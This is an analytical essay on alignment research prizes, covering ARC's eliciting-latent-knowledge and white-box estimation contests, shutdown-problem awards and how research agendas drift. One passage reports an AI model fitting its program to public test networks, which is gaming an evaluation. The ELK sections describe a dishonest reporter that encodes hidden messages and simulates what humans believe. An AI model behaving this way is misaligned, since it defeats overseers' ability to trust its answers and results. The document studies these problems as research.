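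More than half of the winning entries that ARC listed proposed making the reporter, the part of the network that answers questions, useful to a second AI. The second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal calculations, and training rewards the reporter if the answers help. Honest answers ought to help more because they pass on information from the predictor, whereas a human simulator's answers contain only what a person would believe.

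But a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its answers. "The diamond is safe" might mean one thing to the second AI and "Yes, it's still there" another. Entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that answers to different questions were consistent. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its code in facts people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. This could work even if people asked only about the vault. Once somebody may have tampered with the camera, people can't settle many facts about the vault from the footage, so the reporter can send its message by choosing among believable answers. ARC gave honourable mentions to entries that the simple code could defeat, and prizes to those that only the more elaborate code could defeat.

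Marks had a different idea, which was to penalise reporters for sudden changes in their answers. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so the footage shows nothing wrong. Events in the vault hardly differ between the ninth and tenth attempts, and an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about both, but a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe".

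Applying the penalty requires a way to tell when two situations are almost the same. The obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states, but ARC gave a counterexample in which the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but reverses the meaning, so in this case the honest reporter is the one whose answers change abruptly. ARC looked for a better definition of continuity that would favour the honest reporter but found none.

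Other winners suggested starting with a simple predictor, for which honesty may be the reporter's easiest way to answer questions, and updating the reporter slightly each time the predictor improves. ARC thought this resembled a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers, that models which learn honesty early will keep it because staying honest takes only small changes. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different way of predicting. The new method has little influence on predictions at first, but an honest reporter needs a complete translation of it from the start. If simulating a person is simpler than that translation, training may add a human simulator for the new method, leaving the reporter honest about some things and not others.

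### What ARC learned

Several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and their number and quality surprised ARC. However, most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the proposals were more similar to one another than it had expected.

That overlap can help estimate how many approaches are still missing, much as marked fish help ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. If ARC had thought of 40 approaches, and entrants working independently had thought of 50, including 36 of ARC's, the entrants would have found 90 percent of ARC's approaches. A reasonable guess is that they would also have found 90 percent of all the approaches people are likely to think of. The total would then be about 56, with only two not yet found by either group. But the entrants had all read ARC's report, which listed its strategies, before they started.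 Some of the overlap must come from that, so ARC had less reason to think it had found nearly everything.

ARC said that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it didn't have time to correct mistakes. It also said that failing to win was not a consistent sign of an idea's value. A donor could therefore use the list of winners to find people worth talking to, but not to rule anyone out.

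None of the winning strategies solved the problem. The following year, a LessWrong moderator knew of no proposal that ARC had considered especially promising, and ARC went on to develop its own ideas. Some contest entrants had wanted to recognise a human simulator by its internal structure, but ARC replied that the simulator could be scrambled beyond recognition. The possibility of scrambling is also why ARC now plans to watch networks during training as well as studying the finished weights.

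### A smaller prize for a sharper question

In 2023 ARC offered a prize for solving two exact mathematical problems about filling in missing numbers. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose one quantity has a correlation of 0.9 with a second, and the second has a correlation of 0.9 with a third. The missing correlation between the first and third must be at least 0.62, because a lower value would give some combination of the three quantities an impossible negative variance.

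ARC wanted a fast way to do this for enormous tables in which most entries are missing. It wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of the precision, so that each extra decimal place would add a fixed amount of work. With polynomial growth, each extra decimal place might multiply the work by ten or more.

No one fully solved either problem. In *Matrix completion prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced three $500 prizes for partial contributions and concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. ARC guessed that polynomial growth was possible but would be hard to achieve. A few weeks later, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions with polynomial growth.

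ARC had wanted its estimates to avoid impossible values, like the negative variance above, in every case. After the contest, and a proof by Eric Neyman that almost certainly no fast method could meet a related requirement, it decided to require this only in particular cases that someone had checked. The $1,500 contest helped change ARC's goal, which is hard to say of the $274,000 one. But a failed contest is good evidence that a problem is hard only if capable people tried to solve it, and ARC couldn't know how many had.

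### Why the AI Alignment Prize ended

Earlier, Christiano had funded a prize for good alignment work of any kind. It ran for four rounds.

| Round | Entries | Winning entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano planned to give away $5,000 in the first round of their prize but tripled the sum because the entries were so good. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev raised the total from $10,000 to $15,000. Participation then fell sharply, and the organisers stopped after the fourth round.

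The prize money per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. One organiser thought that the prize lacked prestige and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, but suspected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Some readers had stopped considering the prize because the winners were usually people who already worked on alignment and would have done the same work anyway.

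Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay explaining her research agenda. She said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she dislikes publishing anything without substantial theorems. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the essay above all for explaining why she worked on her problems, in enough detail for others to disagree with her. Funders often lack this kind of explanation, and here a modest prize was enough to get one written.

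Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month, but a reader who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it. If it had been available, ARC might have used it three years later.

### Paying for a better understanding of a problem

The AI Alignment Awards of 2022 and 2023 were more specific. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a program trained to collect a coin at the end of each game level may instead learn to run to the end and ignore the coin. The second was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to cause or prevent this. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to support the shutdown contest.

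The organisers received 118 entries. They gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and some honourable mentions of $1,000. The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard and proposed training agents to have no preference about when shutdown happens.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive rules conflict. Under the first rule, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average score. Under the second, if one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever each action's chance of shutdown. Snyder's proof uses a choice among four actions, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers.

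| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 | 1 | 7.3 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 9 | 2.7 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 8 | 7.3 |
| D | 10% | 9 | 2 | 2.7 |

By the first rule, the agent prefers A to B and C to D. By the second, it prefers B to C, because 2 is better than 1 and 9 is better than 8, and it prefers D to A for the same reason. So it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and can never settle on a best action. Anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem now has to say which rule their agent breaks, which is how Nate Soares, one of the judges, expected the result to be useful.

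The judges also rewarded entries that showed understanding, even when they doubted the idea. Thane Ruthenis won the top prize for goal misgeneralisation, $11,000, for a mathematical framework. John Wentworth, another judge, wrote that the proposal wasn't particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised, but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. The organisers published comments like this one, so other funders could see why each prize was awarded.

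### A $500 bounty, a wrong proof and an AI-assisted one

Wentworth wanted a problem of his own solved. He and David Lorell study natural latents, which are hidden facts that explain why different observations agree. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 200 times in the morning and 200 times in the afternoon. The coin's bias explains why both batches have a similar share of heads. Once you know the bias, looking at the morning's tosses doesn't help you predict the afternoon's, and you can estimate the bias nearly as well from either batch alone as from both together.

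However, neither batch determines the bias exactly. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to work with hidden facts that either batch nearly determines, such as a rounded value of the bias, because these would make it much easier to prove when two agents can translate each other's concepts. They conjectured that whenever a hidden fact like the exact bias exists, there is also one that either batch nearly determines and that is almost as good.

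Write X and Y for the two observations and Λ for the latent. I(X;Y|Λ) is the information X still gives about Y once Λ is known, and H(Λ|X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once X is known. The errors of the two kinds of latent are then

- stochastic: I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)
- deterministic: I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y).

The conjecture, in the form Lorell later proved, is that the best deterministic error is at most C times the best stochastic error, where C is the same constant for all X and Y with finitely many values.

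In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. Four months later they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). Readers congratulated them, and several asked intelligent questions about the method.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had originally planned to try for the bounty, but instead worked through the proof, hoping to improve the constant, and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they report that one step could increase the error without limit. They then tried and failed to prove the conjecture themselves, but an extensive computer search found no case where the deterministic error was more than about 1.82 times the stochastic error. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in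 the next year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell posted a proof in Lean with C = 1771, after about a month of experimenting with frontier AI models. Other people working with AI systems soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one of them showed that the constant can't be below 1.948. A researcher who had separately written the conjecture in Lean by hand connected the new proof to that version, which confirmed that the AI models had proved the intended statement.

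The bounty probably helped its sponsors most through Harwood and Gillen, who never won it. Without them, Wentworth and Lorell might have built a good deal of further theory on a false proof, since they had said they planned to build on it.

The AI-assisted proof settled whether the conjecture was true, but Lorell thought it was unfit for human readers and still wanted a simpler one. A proof with a constant close to the true value would probably make it clearer why the conjecture holds. One of the people who improved on Lorell's result said they had spent a great many AI tokens on the problem despite not thinking it particularly important for the wider agenda. Wentworth and Lorell, however, had described the problem as a serious bottleneck. A bounty pays the same whether or not the theorem matters, so it can't resolve that disagreement.

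### Who chooses the question

The people who set the question usually judge the answers. Soares had co-written the 2015 paper behind the shutdown contest. The other contest was based on a paper led by Lauro Langosco, who was a judge in the first round of the AI Alignment Awards. Both judges knew the problems well, but they were unlikely to give anyone a prize for arguing that the problems were badly chosen.

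ARC's rules had the same effect. An entrant could win by showing that some of ARC's conditions were impossible or contradicted one another, but not by showing that the conditions would hardly ever occur in practice. One researcher complained that the original report didn't make clear whether eliciting latent knowledge addressed the core of the alignment problem. Soares took up that question in posts published seven and nine months after the report, long after ARC had judged the entries.

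Sponsors can offer money for criticism of the question itself. In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach, iterated amplification, was doomed. He gave $5,000 to the researcher Wei Dai, mainly for points about how hard it would be to teach a system in small pieces to accept correction, and divided the rest between two other critics. He found the contest useful for clarifying his thinking. But the prizes were for his favourite entries, chosen alone or with help, and he did not promise that he could defend his choices.

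Open Philanthropy spent far more on its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which invited challenges to the assumptions behind its grants. It gave $50,000 each to two essays. One argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outpace alignment. A staff member later said that the winning entries had not collectively changed the judges' views very much. Perhaps the essays weren't convincing enough, but people may also be hard to convince when they judge criticism of their own views. A sponsor could reduce this doubt at little extra cost by letting a known critic of the agenda award part of the money.

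### Short efforts, busy judges and new people

Karnofsky had never written his own code or read a textbook on machine learning, and he spent roughly 10 to 15 hours devising the proposals that would have earned him $15,000. It is encouraging that a newcomer to the technical details could do so well, but his result also shows that a prize like this can reward work done quickly and with little technical background.

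ARC paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal. An entrant with an average chance of winning could therefore expect more than $90 an hour for 15 hours of work, but less than $3 an hour for three months of full-time work, so people will enter with ideas they can develop in a weekend. Such a prize suits a search for overlooked tricks, but not a problem like logical uncertainty, where finding the right definition took years.

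Judging also takes a lot of time. If each of the 197 proposals took two hours to read, discuss and answer, ARC spent nearly 400 hours on them, or ten weeks of one researcher's time. Established experts might not enter. A critic of the AI Alignment Awards thought that the judging panel, which had no senior machine learning researcher, would make it look as if no such researcher took the field seriously. An organiser replied that the contests were meant to get more people thinking about central problems and weren't designed to attract established researchers.

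ARC gave a similar reason for its contest. It said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it was willing to reward ideas it already knew. Karnofsky argued in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that more people should spend time learning to think like ARC's researchers, because this would improve the general standard of reasoning about AI risk.

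There is some evidence that this worked. One recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, said the award made them want to try harder at the problem. A researcher who criticized how ARC had presented the problem still believed the report and contest had strongly influenced how a new group of researchers approached alignment. Jacob Hilton, who won money in the first batch, later joined ARC's research staff, though he already worked at OpenAI and might have moved anyway.

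The entrants also improved the statement of the problem. ARC had invited "dumb questions" and received more than a hundred comments. One reader noticed that a sentence in the report seemed to have "dishonest reporter" where it should have had "honest reporter". Another suggested changing a counterexample so that it no longer depended on someone tampering with the training data, which makes it harder to dismiss.

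If the contest led to even two or three extra years of good full-time research, it was probably worth $274,000. ARC could have tested this by asking the winners a year later whether they still worked on alignment. A donor considering a similar contest should ask in advance for such a survey.

Recruitment is a weaker argument for prizes when AI systems write the entries. Anyone can now ask a model for a hundred training strategies, and judges would have to read them all without finding anyone to recruit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) scores most entries to its 2026 contest automatically, but it still reserves $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that it thinks most improves its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* warn that it is less interested in opaque code that language models have optimised.

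## Contests scored against a measurable target

Entrants in ARC's 2026 contest try to predict a neural network's average output from its weights more accurately than they could by running the network on random inputs. ARC can score entries automatically because it now has a question with a numerical answer. A donor who can't follow ARC's theory can still see who is ahead, and an outsider can beat ARC's methods without first persuading anyone at ARC.

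### From the vault to a number

ARC followed up the ELK report by trying to detect when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. A computer can do this only if it has an explanation of the usual reason, so ARC needed a way to write down explanations of a network's behaviour.

For a time, ARC described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which proves that software behaves as intended. ARC's explanations are looser than proofs. Each starts from the assumption that different parts of a calculation are unrelated, then adds corrections where someone finds a connection. An explanation could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard for people to understand, and a separate algorithm would turn it into an estimate.

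ARC was already producing such estimates before 2025 but had no standard for deciding whether they were good enough. It then chose the standard described in its paper *Competing with sampling*, that a method should do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Anyone can test a method against that standard, either with a proof or by running it and random sampling and comparing their errors.

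### Why rare failures are the reason

Suppose a developer builds a detector that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector's average result over many inputs is the probability of a catastrophe. The developer could train the model to lower this probability while searching for inputs that raise it.

The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run the model on random inputs and count how many cause one. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, a developer who tries a million inputs has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing none and so having nothing to correct.

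Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one in a million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately with about three million runs in total.

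The saving depends on the explanation being right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The detector can also be wrong. A model cleverer than the detector might disguise a catastrophic output as a harmless one. This is the vault problem ARC started with, and ARC obtained a measurable target partly by setting it aside. ARC believes its research can address this problem too, but estimating the detector's average more accurately doesn't make the detector harder to fool.

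### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a network with weights θ and two inputs, c and x. The task is to estimate its average output over random values of x when c is known. Averaging the outputs for N random values of x gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes ε² for 1/N, so a smaller ε means more runs and a smaller error.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that every type of network has an estimator G that does at least this well. For any weights θ there must be an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the list of weights, such that for every ε

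E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error of sampling. Up to a constant factor, the estimator may take no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.

The extra input c prevents the estimator from simply copying the average output from the explanation. For that to work with a random c, the explanation would have to list the answer for every possible c, which would usually make it far too long.

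The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define formally but which roughly means that it deduces the average from the network's structure. Suppose an explanation implies that the average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator treats those inputs as 100 exceptions, which hardly change the average if there are billions of others, until it has an explanation of why the network keeps returning 1. An estimator that depended on seeing typical cases would have the same trouble with rare catastrophes as sampling does, which is a reason for the requirement even though it seems perverse in this example.

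ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have little structure to explain. For example, a network might ignore all but ten of its input bits and give an arbitrary answer, 0 or 1, for each of the 1,024 combinations. An estimator with time for only 512 runs can do no better than check half the combinations and guess 0.5 for the rest. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, which is still too large to detect a one-in-a-billion failure.

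Even if the principle were true, it wouldn't be enough for the safety application, because an estimator that only matched sampling would still need about a billion runs' worth of computation to produce a useful estimate for a one-in-a-billion failure. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because training creates structure that sampling can't use.

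An explanation might also exist without anyone being able to find it. In a second version of the principle, another algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation step by step, in about the same time as the training takes. If this works, a developer would pay roughly twice as much for training. Alongside its own research, ARC lists a sequence of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about ARC's overall vision and several obstacles it faces.

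### Estimating from the weights

The simplest networks show why the idea is attractive and why it gets hard. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. It adds three times the first to four times the second, then applies a ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

One could estimate the neuron's average output by drawing 100 pairs of inputs and averaging the outputs. This estimate would typically be off by about 0.29. The average can also be calculated exactly from the weights, without running the neuron. The sum has a normal distribution with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its average after a ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

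We now add a second neuron with weights 4 and 3, and a third that applies another ReLU to the first neuron's output minus the second's.

| How one estimates the third neuron's average | Result |
|---|---|
| Treat the first two neurons as unrelated and their difference as normal | 1.65 |
| Allow for the correlation between them, but still treat the difference as normal | 0.39 |
| Exact answer | 0.28 |

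The first estimate is far too high because the two neurons nearly always rise and fall together. The second is still wrong because both neurons output zero for about 45 percent of inputs, so their difference is often exactly zero, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for. Sampling needs only about 36 runs to do as well as the second estimate.

ARC's method, cumulant propagation, is meant to reduce this remaining error by tracking more statistics. The first cumulant of a quantity is its average, the second is its variance, and the third measures how lopsided its distribution is. Higher cumulants describe other departures from a normal distribution. There are also cumulants for pairs and larger groups of neurons. The method estimates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before, through to the output.

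However, a layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 entries in its table of pairs and nearly 17 million in its table of triples, so the method can't keep adding larger tables. Each layer then passes on a small error, and these errors can add up in a deep network.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC had found methods that beat sampling on very wide networks but broke down as the networks got deeper. It was confident that someone could improve them, so it organised a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts technical competitions online. Entrants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the final layer. The weights are random, the inputs come from the standard normal distribution, and every neuron uses a ReLU.

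| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 0.5 million | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Computing budget per network, in operations | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prize pool | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The entrants' budget in each round is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The organisers compare each estimate with a reference answer, which they get from many more runs, using about 15,000 times the entrants' budget, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

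Each network's score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget the program used, with a minimum fraction of 0.1. The final score is the average over all test networks, and lower is better. With plain sampling, halving the number of runs doubles the error and halves the multiplier, so the score stays the same until the program reaches the minimum fraction. An entrant therefore has to get more accuracy from each operation to move up the ranking.

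Entrants could use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. No contest can refute that claim, because a contest can only show whether anyone has found such an algorithm yet.

### Phase 1 went to sampling

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's survey, made with help from an AI model, of the entries that had public explanations. It reports that the best of these ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so only the input's direction is hard to average over. Four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over all possible directions. One entrant suspected that AI models had steered people towards similar designs, which would make the teams' agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

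Scores were tiny, so the table gives them in billionths.

| Phase 1 method | Score, in billionths |
|---|---|
| Team Puffi's estimate from the weights alone | 1,653 |
| The grader's own plain sampling | 647 |
| Team Puffi's chosen directions, with a correction from the weights | 91 |
| The leader after the final public rescoring, with no published method | 18 |

Team Puffi entered both a sampling method and an estimate from the weights, and the estimate from the weights did 18 times worse. But the team also used the weights to calculate what the ninth layer should look like and adjusted the sampling method's final answer accordingly, which reduced the error by 17.6 percent.

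ARC's own method did badly at depth 32. An earlier version of the survey, also called *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports another participant's test of ARC's program for tracking third cumulants. The program gave a 46-fold improvement at depth 4, but at depth 32 the improvement was 1.3-fold and unstable. With fourth cumulants added, the program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The participant also found that the errors neither grow nor shrink much from one layer to the next, so they accumulate over 32 layers.

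These figures come only from participants who chose to write about their work. But some of the results go beyond leaderboard positions. One entrant proved that, for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, no other fixed set of that many directions with non-negative weights can have an error even 0.03 percent lower. Another tested how well a perfect version of the method could do by giving a running program the true averages and correlations at every layer. That version would have scored 55 billionths, so nobody could catch the leader by improving those two statistics alone.

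Participants also wrote down what had failed. One listed 69 research directions and the measurement that had ruled out each of them.

### A wider network in Phase 2

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* acknowledges that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be forms of sampling. The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

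In September, 504aldo, a participant working alone, was in about tenth place with an estimate computed from the weights. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports a score of 5.4 billionths and says that analytic methods were beating sampling by a factor of about 200. ARC's published algorithm with third cumulants would have needed 3.7 times the budget for a network of this size. 504aldo reorganised the calculation, added an approximate fourth cumulant, and got it to run in a quarter of the budget.

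This shows that outsiders can improve ARC's methods a great deal, as ARC had predicted. It is weaker evidence that avoiding sampling is best in general, because the organisers, as they acknowledged, had chosen the new network shape to suit such methods after seeing the Phase 1 results. Jamesrahenry had also found the depth at which plain sampling catches up with a simple analytic method. At a width of 64 neurons, sampling caught up before 24 layers, but at a width of 1,024 it took at least 48. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly on this boundary, and the Phase 2 networks were well inside the region where the analytic method does better.

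ARC could make the next result more convincing by publishing a map like this in advance, with a forecast of which method will win at each size. An outsider could then tell whether ARC had predicted the result or chosen a favourable test.

The public leaderboards don't settle who won either phase. The organisers decide the prizes by running each team's chosen entries again on new networks.

### What people do to a number

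When a prize depends on a score, people and their AI systems look for ways to raise the score without improving the method. In one entry, GPT 5.5 fitted its program to the public test networks. A second AI model caught this when it checked the work, and the entrant added safeguards against it. When another model later generated its own test cases, the entrant banned the agents from using them to evaluate the program.

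Another possible case came from the discussion forum. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner noticed that one entry used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which seemed very unlikely to happen by chance. The organisers replied that only the new networks would count for prizes. This is a good defence, and an easy one, because a computer can generate any number of random networks. Producing a fresh set of large trained networks for every contest would be far harder.

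The reference answers also contain small errors, because they are averages over about a billion runs rather than the true averages. *Phase 1 write-up* puts this noise at about 0.2 billionths, and another entrant put it at 0.06. This makes no difference for most entries. But two entries at the top of the Phase 1 board had errors of only a few billionths, and at that level it is hard to tell whether a program has estimated the true average or matched the reference's errors. Both entries disappeared in the final rescoring. Jamesrahenry describes them as "removed, not explained", so outsiders learned nothing from what had looked like the contest's best results.

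Counting computation caused even more trouble. AIcrowd's software adds up the operations that each program performs, but one of its functions counted multiplications and left out the additions that went with them. An entrant who used it could get nearly twice the intended budget. The entrant who found this disclosed it and didn't put the affected entry forward for a prize. During Phase 1, AIcrowd also changed how much high-precision arithmetic counted toward the budget. Another *Phase 1 write-up* records that this change moved an unchanged program's score from 997 to 1,768 billionths.

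For Phase 2, AIcrowd required all computation to go through its counter and banned outside numerical software that Phase 1 had allowed, so programs that depended on that software had to be rewritten. This made the comparison fairer, but people still found mistakes in the counter. The organisers planned to correct it and rescore the affected entries before teams made their final choices.

Even honest work can drift towards whatever the score rewards. 504aldo's program reached nearly its final accuracy early on. Four later versions changed only how it multiplied matrices and used memory, and they lowered the score from 7.8 to 5.4 billionths without making the estimates any more accurate. More efficient computation is useful, but ARC learned nothing about neural networks from this part of the improvement.

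### Why the best entrants stay quiet

An entrant who is close to winning $25,000 has good reason not to explain their method while rivals can still copy it. One Phase 1 participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

504aldo published everything more than a month before Phase 2 closed, after concluding that first place was out of reach. A commenter soon counted 13 exact copies of the program under other people's names. But the post also attracted useful work. A participant ranked around 80th found a one-line change that cut the program's computation by about 3.5 percent. Another tested a claim about fourth cumulants and got a very different result. 504aldo checked, found that they had measured different things, and corrected the original description.

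When 504aldo posted, the leader had a score about half as large and hadn't published a method. 504aldo could rule out many explanations for the difference but admitted not knowing the real one.

ARC knows more than the public because the organisers hold the code for every entry, but that code may still be hard to understand. 504aldo reports that Claude wrote every line of the program and that nobody knows why one of its most valuable shortcuts works. Claude offered an explanation, but nobody has validated it.

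AIcrowd has promised a report on the final results that will classify the submitted methods. A sponsor could also pay score prizes only to winners who publish their methods after the deadline. Leaders could still protect their position by keeping their methods secret during the contest, but other researchers would eventually benefit from them.

### The prize for insight

These problems help explain why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offers a discretionary prize. ARC wants ideas it can use on other networks, and a low score doesn't show whether an entry contains any. A program might win because someone tuned its constants for this one type of network, or because its code is very efficient.

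A good score doesn't show which parts of a program contribute to it. One Phase 1 entrant, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, designed a program around a learned component and ran about 90 experiments on it. Later, deleting the component changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure, although it had used 61 percent of the computation.

ARC's judges will probably read the explanations of the highest-scoring entries first. They will look for the entry whose new mechanistic ideas improved most on known methods. Entrants must say how much they relied on AI, and should label unchecked explanations as guesses. The judges may skip an entry if they notice its author stating doubtful claims as fact.

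Offering prizes for both the best score and the best idea is better than offering either alone. The score makes it hard for the judges to reward an elegant idea that doesn't work, and the judges can pass over a high-scoring entry that teaches them nothing. But the idea prize depends on ARC's opinion of what counts as insight, and ARC prefers the kind of method it already believes in. Phase 2 also gives $80,000 to the three best scores and only $20,000 to the best idea, so an entrant who has both a good score and a good idea still has reason to keep quiet until the end.

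### Random networks and trained ones

The largest doubt about the contest is whether success on random networks will help with trained ones. This matters because knowing the average output of an untrained network is not useful in itself.

ARC is betting that it can start from random weights, as training does, and work out how to adjust its estimates after each training step. It also argues that random networks are in one way harder than trained ones, because they contain little structure for an estimator to use. A method that matches sampling on random networks might therefore do much better than sampling on trained ones.

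But the methods that work on random networks may depend on the randomness. When thousands of unrelated weights add up, the result is usually close to a normal distribution, and a few cumulants describe it well. Training can arrange the weights so that high-order relationships matter most. ARC has studied a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work for the worst choices of those weights. It has made progress with a different method, which relies on an explanation recorded during training, but the network is very simple.

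The contest doesn't test explanations, and finding them is the part of ARC's plan that Christiano gives less than even odds. A random network needs no explanation, so the estimator receives only the weights. Some entries also use constants that people fitted to a handful of random networks. This works because large random networks are statistically similar, whereas two trained networks may have learned completely different things.

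A program can similarly estimate a neuron's average output to within a fraction of a percent and still miss something that happens once in a billion inputs. ARC chose sampling as the method to beat because sampling handles such rare events poorly, but the contest scores only averages, which sampling estimates reasonably well.

A donor should treat the contest as good evidence about one early stage of ARC's agenda. It shows that this stage is hard, that outsiders can make fast progress on it, and that the results depend on the shape of the network. ARC could learn more by repeating the contest on small networks after ten, a hundred and a thousand training steps, and measuring how much the best method still outperforms sampling. If that advantage disappeared after a few training steps, and explanations recorded during training didn't restore it, better scores on random networks would no longer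 be a reason to fund the agenda.

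## How an agenda changes course, and when that is drift

If ARC's methods stopped beating sampling after a few training steps, ARC would have to change course. Its donors would then have to decide whether the new plan came from something ARC had learned or from a wish to keep going. MIRI's donors have faced this question five times since 2014, counting MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its results. MIRI explained most of these changes in public, so its history is useful for working out how to tell learning from drift.

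### Three kinds of drift

A group drifts inward when it starts to judge success only by its own standards. For example, theorists who once hoped that engineers would use their definitions may later be satisfied if their colleagues find the definitions illuminating.

A group drifts towards tractable work when it keeps its mission statement but works on whatever is easy to show or fund. For example, if a donor pays for research on detecting lies told by AI systems smarter than people, the group may spend years testing lie detectors on small models because each experiment produces a paper in six months.

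A group can also drift towards another mission, taking its staff, reputation and donors with it. *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, argues that this happened to much of the field. People who worried about alignment wanted safety to advance faster than AI capabilities, but the two leading AI companies, now rivals, both began as attempts to make AI safe. The retrospective blames a habit of treating powerful AI as inevitable, which made contributing to it seem harmless. One commenter replied that capabilities were easier to advance than safety, and that warning people about powerful AI was bound to make some of them race to build it. The two sides would have less to argue about if the companies' founders had said beforehand how much they were willing to speed up AI.

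Any of these moves can also be the right decision. Three kinds of evidence help to separate learning from drift:

- The group wrote down beforehand what would count as failure.
- A particular result or argument prompted the change.
- The group explained the change in public afterwards.

A written failure condition is the best protection against inward drift, because a group that sets its own standard can lower it without noticing. If theorists promise to stop unless they can explain a particular small network by a set date, anyone can check whether they succeeded.

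When researchers move to easier work, their reason for the move matters most. They can justify it by arguing that the easier problem contains the same obstacle as the harder one. Getting more done is a poor reason, since that would happen whether or not the easier problem mattered.

Donors most need a public explanation when the mission itself changes, because they gave money for the old mission and may not want to fund the new one.

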